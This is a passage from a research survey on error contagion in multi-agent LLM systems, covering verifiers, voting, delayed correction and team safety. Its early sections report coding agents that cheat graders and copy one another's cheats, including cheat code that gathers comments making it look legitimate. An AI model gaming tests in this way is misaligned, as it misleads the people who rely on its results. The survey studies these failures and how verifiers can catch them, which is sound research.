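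Most of the early cheating cannot have come from copying the planted agent, because it had only six neighbours, at most about 3 percent of the 191 agents that were free to choose. A more likely cause is that agents saw honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. Each network therefore had many cheats that arose without copying as well as copied ones, so the rise from 11 to 30 percent does not measure R for a single cheat.

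The gap between 44 and 2 percent may also overstate the influence of neighbours. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although their networks also had a planted cheater. If the 2 percent includes these agents, part of the gap comes from the choice of problem. Still, the controlled experiments leave little doubt that agents copy cheats. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

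### When honest work dilutes a cheat

Whether a cheat spreads through a shared collection of programs also depends on how much honest work the collection contains. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a threshold for this case. Each agent reads k programs that passed the grader, and a small share x of those programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is about k·x. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after seeing one cheat among its k examples, and u the probability that it solves a task honestly without seeing any. The next agents then produce about k·x·θ cheats for every u honest solutions, so the share of cheats multiplies by

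R = k·θ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 on easy tasks, which agents solve 80 percent of the time, and the cheat fades. On hard tasks, which they solve 30 percent of the time, R is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to copy it. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without an example, but some of Vaid's agents did.

Hu and colleagues trained small models that learned to cheat, then gave the models' programs to other agents as examples. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along chains of agents. On hard tasks, however, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the programs acquired comments that made it look increasingly legitimate. The estimated R was above 1 when the examples included such comments.

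Cheating rates varied widely between models. After ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, OpenAI's models copied cheats readily, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The studies used different tasks and model versions, so they do not support a general ranking of the companies' models.

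### Can a network be reliable and resist contagion?

More links let agents compare more answers, but they also give errors more paths to spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when a network can be reliable and still limit the spread of errors. In their example, 32 agents each have a 65 percent chance of being right, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours for this vote to be right 90 percent of the time.

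Resistance to errors sets an upper limit. Suppose an agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average before correcting it, and an exposed neighbour adopts the error with probability q. If the agent has d neighbours, the average number who adopt the error from it is R = 0.12·q·d.

| Chance of adoption, q | Most neighbours with R below 1 | Numbers of neighbours that meet both demands |
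|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12 | none |

The lower limit assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which the measurements in the previous section make doubtful. If the agents are all right or all wrong together in 30 percent of cases and otherwise independent, even an unlimited number of neighbours would give only 89.5 percent accuracy, so no network could reach the target, whatever the value of q.

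The upper limit depends on how agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed communication budget among its neighbours, doubling the number of neighbours halves each one's exposure, so R stays the same however dense the network is. Adding readers to a shared record does not reduce each reader's exposure, because every reader sees everything in it.

In simulations by Niu and colleagues, R = 1 was not a sharp boundary. With q = 1/3, an error reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6 percent of runs at R = 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at R = 1.2.

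The researchers also tested six agents running on Grok 4.3. A planted false claim persuaded an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. In each case, one third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim. This fraction follows from the design, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its own evidence and its neighbour's claim were, and only two of the six agents had evidence weaker than the claim. The model followed these ratings in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that the number of neighbours persuaded equals the number exposed multiplied by the fraction that adopt the claim, but it does not show how easily agents adopt errors in practice.

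The fully linked network also shows that a high R at the start does not always lead to a large cascade. In the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, an average of 1.67 of the other five agents, or one third, adopted the claim immediately. No others adopted it later, because they all had evidence at least as reliable as the claim.

### Preferences that change with group size

Imitation can also produce a shared preference that no single agent had. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues until the group settles on one word. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each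 model's word probabilities for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

In tests of four models on 11 pairs of words, groups of 24 agents sometimes strengthened the preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when single agents were neutral. For one pair on which GPT-4o was neutral, groups of three settled on the word that groups favoured 60 percent of the time. This rose to 72 percent for groups of ten, 98 percent for groups of 100 and almost 100 percent for groups of 1,000.

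A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they mostly cancel out, and the outcome depends on a slight but consistent tendency in how agents respond to their memories. Testing one agent with an empty memory cannot reveal this tendency. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, for two of the word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to settle on either word.

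The main simulations show that results from a small group can be misleading about a larger one. Single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Neither word is correct, so these results concern bias and not factual error. The simulations also assume that all agents use the same model and that any two can meet.

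## Checking between agents, and correction that comes too late

Developers often place a verifier between two agents, meaning an agent or program that checks an output and then corrects or rejects it. If the verifier removes a share c of the error at each hop, the gain falls from g to

g·(1 − c)

If the chain has a gain of g and the verifier removes a fraction c of the error, the inherited error shrinks only if g(1 − c) is below 1, so c must be larger than 1 − 1/g. A chain with a gain of 1.2 needs a verifier that removes more than about 17 percent of the error, and a chain with a gain of 2 needs one that removes more than half.

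A verifier that barely meets this condition still leaves a large error, because the agents keep adding new error. Suppose each agent has a gain of 1.2 and adds 0.1 of new error, and the verifier checks the agent's whole output. The error settles at 2 if the verifier removes 20 percent of the error in each output, and at 0.125 if it removes 50 percent.

A strong verifier doesn't have to check every hop. At a gain of 1.2 per hop, removing half of the error every three hops keeps it from growing (1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.86), but doing so every four hops does not (1.2⁴ × 0.5 = 1.04). The same arithmetic applied to one automated car among human drivers.

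These calculations assume that c is the same for errors of every size. A reviewer that notices only large errors works more like the budget limit in the Beer Game and lets small ones keep growing.

### False alarms

A verifier can also damage correct work. In the right-or-wrong model, suppose that it repairs a share c of wrong outputs and spoils a share f of right ones. If a share v of outputs is wrong before the check, the share afterwards is

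(1 − c)·v + f·(1 − v)

If agents make a new error 2 percent of the time and never repair an inherited one, the share of wrong outputs eventually approaches 100 percent without checks. A verifier that repairs half of the wrong outputs and spoils none keeps that share at 2 percent. If the verifier also spoils 5 percent of the right outputs, the share settles at 10.6 percent.

In a short chain, this second verifier adds more errors than it fixes. After one agent, it raises the share of wrong outputs from 2 to 5.9 percent, because there are 49 right outputs it could spoil for every wrong one it could repair. The checked chain has a lower share of wrong outputs than the unchecked one only from the sixth agent on. The more reliable the agents are, the fewer false alarms a verifier must raise for checking to reduce errors.

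### Errors that the verifier cannot see

Adding verifiers raises c less when they all miss the same errors. If one check lets 28 percent of errors through, three independent checks would let through only 2.2 percent. But suppose a tenth of all errors are ones that no verifier catches, and each check independently misses a fifth of the rest. One check still lets through 28 percent, but three let through 10.7 percent, and no number of checks gets below 10 percent. The three gates in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline all used the same matching rules and behaved much like this.

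Han (2026) works out the general case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. A system returns an answer only if it passes k checks in a row. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes all k with probability αᵏ, and the share of wrong answers that get through is the average of αᵏ. This share is larger than (average α)ᵏ unless α is the same for every wrong answer. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are mostly those with a high α, so later checks catch a smaller share of them.

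In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong at first. Each check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30 percent of the wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Checks | If checks were independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
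| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The two columns agree after one check, so testing a single check would not reveal the difference. After five checks, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 20.

False alarms can make extra checks harmful here too. In another example, a check accepts on average 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69 percent after one check to 78.7 percent after five, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. By then, the verifier almost always accepts the errors that remain, but it still rejects many of the right answers. All the figures come from calculations or synthetic data, and Han has not yet measured the correlation for a real pair of agent and verifier.

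An experimenter could make such a measurement with little effort by collecting an agent's own wrong answers and asking the verifier to judge each one twice. In a simulation with 4,000 wrong answers, two verdicts on each gave an estimated correlation of 0.27, when the true value was 0.30. Finding out whether some errors always pass takes far more verdicts. With five per answer, Han could barely distinguish a verifier that always accepts a particular tenth of errors from one that accepts that tenth 97 percent of the time.

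A test of a verifier must use the agent's own errors, because a verifier built on the same model may share its blind spots. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A test with planted errors can therefore make a verifier look more reliable than it will be in use.

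Verifiers' blind spots matter more in a chain that amplifies errors. Suppose each agent has a gain of 1.2, and verifiers at every hop remove 80 percent of visible errors but cannot see a tenth of the initial error. At the first hop the total error falls to a third of its original size, which makes the chain look safer than it is, because the invisible part still grows by 20 percent per hop. The total is smallest after three hops, at 0.19 of its original size, and by the thirteenth hop it is larger than at the start.

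### Choosing a different verifier

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of verifier matters, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. Unlike the gain of a hop, verifier gain is an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time and a verifier accepts 90 percent of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones, 82 percent of accepted answers are right, so the verifier gain is 22 points. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

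Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of models from another family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Better problem solvers also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, so a stronger model isn't necessarily better at checking its own work.

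Self-checking may also have shown weak results partly because some models had already checked their answers while writing them, leaving fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, respectively, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of these questions, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

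Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that rely on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result with checks at every hop comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

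Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next agent. No agent received the rest of the history, so the context stayed short however long the task became.

For every move, the program sampled several answers from the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and accepted the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

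pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each sample is right 99.9 percent of the time, a lead of two votes gives odds of about a million to one that a step is right. Over a million steps, the chance of finishing without an error is only 35 percent. A lead of three gives odds of about a billion to one and raises that chance to 99.9 percent. Each further vote in the required lead allows a task about a thousand times as long, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s·ln s.

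The cost rises much faster if each agent handles several steps, because votes count together only if they match exactly, and the chance that an agent gets all m steps right is pᵐ. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the required lead stays the same, agents that each handle 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much in total as agents that handle one. With 1,000 steps each, they cost about 23,000 times as much.

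In the actual run, the program required a lead of three votes, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The program also discarded any answer over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. These filters mattered mainly because errors were not fully independent. Without them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain.

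One step needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong answers for this step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and made an illegal move. Two of the competing answers contained this move but described the resulting position differently, so the program counted their votes separately. If the descriptions had matched, the program would have combined their votes, making it harder for the right answer to win.

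Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most common at even one step in a million, more votes make failure more certain. The right answer was the most common one throughout this puzzle, but not for the estimation questions described earlier, where copies of a model shared most of their error, or for the orders in the Beer Game.

The method prevents fresh errors but does not correct inherited ones. If a wrong position had won a vote, the next agents would have worked from it and would have had no record of earlier positions to check it against. In the recursion, the gain for inherited error may still be 1, but the fresh error added at each hop is close to zero.

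The puzzle suits this approach because the position contains everything the next agent needs, so a handoff loses no information, and because a program can tell whether two answers match. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task in advance. They acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan. In a preliminary experiment with a more general system, agents divided multiplication problems into smaller ones themselves. With enough votes, they got every five-digit problem right and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. Each sentence in a financial report could be worded correctly in many ways, so a similar system would need another way to decide when two drafts agree.

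### Checks that no agent carries out

In the Hanoi system, a program forced a vote at every step. Many teams let the agents decide whether to check anything. The share of errors removed, c, is then the chance that an agent checks, times the chance that it notices the error, times the chance that it fixes it. If each of these is 50 percent, c is only 12.5 percent, which is too low to stop errors from growing in a chain with a gain of 1.2.

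Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than a single agent but behaved less ethically or safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. A manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, and the researchers compared the team's result with a single agent's.

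With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

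Reviews did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped most on that task. The researchers also had the manager write a document of safety requirements. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The middle column shows the sepsis improvement that remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

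| Arrangement | Sepsis | Sepsis, after adjustment | News recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage and most of the benefit of a safety lead. This fits the researchers' explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent stays within its own part of the job and leaves problems with the whole to others. At least one agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases in only 27 percent of ordinary team runs. The document, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program. It seems instead to have made each agent more cautious in its own part.

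The evidence for a safety lead alone is weaker than the sepsis result suggests. On the news recommender, its 1.5-point benefit was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the sepsis task, it had no effect for Opus 4.1, where the gap was already small. Combining the lead with the document was more reliable, but still did worse than a single agent on the recommender.

The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the differences between them are good evidence of cause and effect. They only observed the testing and fixing, so the adjustment is weaker evidence about the mechanism. The study also used only Anthropic's models. Because the goals conflicted, a lower safety score usually came with a better business score, so the lower safety scores partly reflect a different compromise between the goals rather than mistakes.

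### Why late correction can make errors grow

In a pipeline that runs once, even a careful check comes too late if later agents have already used the error. This happened in Singh and Pawar's pipeline when a program checked only the final report.

In a team that exchanges messages over many rounds, a late correction can increase the error. Itkin models agents that move towards their neighbours' opinions in every round, while a verifier pulls them towards the truth. The verifier needs δ rounds to read a claim, find evidence and reply, so its correction fits the error of δ rounds ago. The agents' errors can be split into independent patterns, each of which follows

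x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−δ)

Here x(t) is the size of the pattern in round t, a is the share of it that remains after the agents have averaged with their neighbours, and β is the strength of the correction. At β = 1, the verifier subtracts the whole error it saw. Averaging quickly removes differences between neighbours, so their a is low. The slowest pattern to disappear is an error that nearly all the agents share. Averaging barely reduces it, so its a is close to 1.

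To find the limit for a = 1, look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Write it as x(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number of magnitude 1 and angle θ, so that the pattern turns by θ in every round. Substituting gives

z − 1 = −β·z^(−δ)

Both sides must have the same magnitude and the same angle. The left side has magnitude 2·sin(θ/2) and angle π/2 + θ/2. The right side has magnitude β and angle π − δθ. Setting the angles equal gives θ = π/(2δ + 1), and setting the magnitudes equal then gives

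β = 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2))

Itkin proves that the error dies out if corrections are weaker than a limit and grows if they are stronger. At that limit, one full oscillation takes 2π/θ = 4δ + 2 rounds.

| Delay in rounds | Strongest stable correction | Length of one oscillation at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 rounds |

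For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. If the delay is at least two rounds, faster averaging (a smaller a) raises the limit. With a delay of two rounds, for example, the limit is 0.65 at a = 0.9 and 0.78 at a = 0.5.

A short run shows how the oscillation arises. The error has been 1 for several rounds when the corrections start to arrive.

| Round | Strength 0.3, delay 2 | Strength 0.8, delay 1 | Strength 0.8, delay 2 |
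|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 6 | −0.26 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.26 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | −2.33 |

In the last column, the agents have overshot the truth by round 2, with an error of −0.60. But the next correction still responds to the original error of 1, so it moves them a further 0.8 in the wrong direction, to −1.40. When the verifier detects the overshoot, it corrects in the other direction for too long, and each swing is larger than the last. A weaker correction or a shorter delay prevents this.

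Slow communication between the agents adds to the problem. If their messages to one another take as long as the corrections, the sum of the two strengths must stay below the same limit. With a delay of two rounds, averaging with a strength of 0.74 makes disagreements grow even without a verifier.

### Tests of the delay limit

Itkin tested the effect of delay with six language models and eight questions that have numerical answers. In each round, a program subtracted half of an earlier error from an agent's current estimate and told the agent to follow the resulting suggestion along with its peers' estimates. In a September 2026 revision, Itkin corrected a mistake in how the program had counted rounds. The delays compared were actually zero and five rounds. Correction is stable only at strengths below 2 with no delay and below 0.285 with a five-round delay, so the strength of 0.5 used in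 the test should be stable in the first case and unstable in the second.

Errors varied more at the longer delay for five of the six models, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error was almost five times as large. Its estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 96 percent of runs at the longer delay and in none at the shorter one. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, showed a weaker effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

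The experiment shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction and overshoot as a result. However, the program had the right answers and computed every correction, so a verifier agent that reads evidence and writes comments might not act in the same way. Itkin also treats the result as exploratory, because the original plan was to analyse only runs in which the estimates moved by at least a set amount, and two of the models had no such runs at the short delay.

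A second study came closer to ordinary fact-checking, but its results don't show whether delayed feedback increased or decreased the variation. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions for 48 rounds with four others that always gave wrong answers. A verifier running on the same model gave feedback based on written evidence, either immediately or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, so many responses were neither right nor wrong. Depending on how these are counted, the five-round delay could have changed the variation by −0.21 to +0.21 on one set of questions and by −0.14 to +0.13 on the other.

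Errors in facts may also behave differently from errors in numbers, because an estimate can be too high or too low, but a share of wrong answers cannot fall below zero. Correction therefore cannot overshoot the truth, but the error can still oscillate. In an example by Itkin, faulty agents add 1 to the error every round while a verifier subtracts the error of the round before. The error then cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

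### Where to place a few correctors

If only a few agents can have access to verified evidence, a developer has to choose which ones. Itkin proposes adding these correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces coherence, a measure proportional to how much the agents' errors would fluctuate under constant random noise in a simplified model without delay. This method achieves at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible reduction for a given number of correctors. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new corrector helps less when others are already nearby.

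One example has 15 agents in three fully linked groups of five, arranged in a row with a single link between neighbouring groups. Eight correctors placed by this method lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most links only to 2.9. The agents with the most links sit next to one another where the groups join, so correctors placed there probably duplicate each other's work. The small advantage over random placement suggests that, with this many correctors, spreading them out matters more than finding the exact best positions.

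The method can also favour the wrong placement if the disturbance is a constant push towards error instead of random noise. In a six-agent network, Itkin found two placements where the one with better coherence had the larger average squared error under a constant push. Like the delay limits, the method does not cover one-way chains, and no one has yet tested it with language-model agents.
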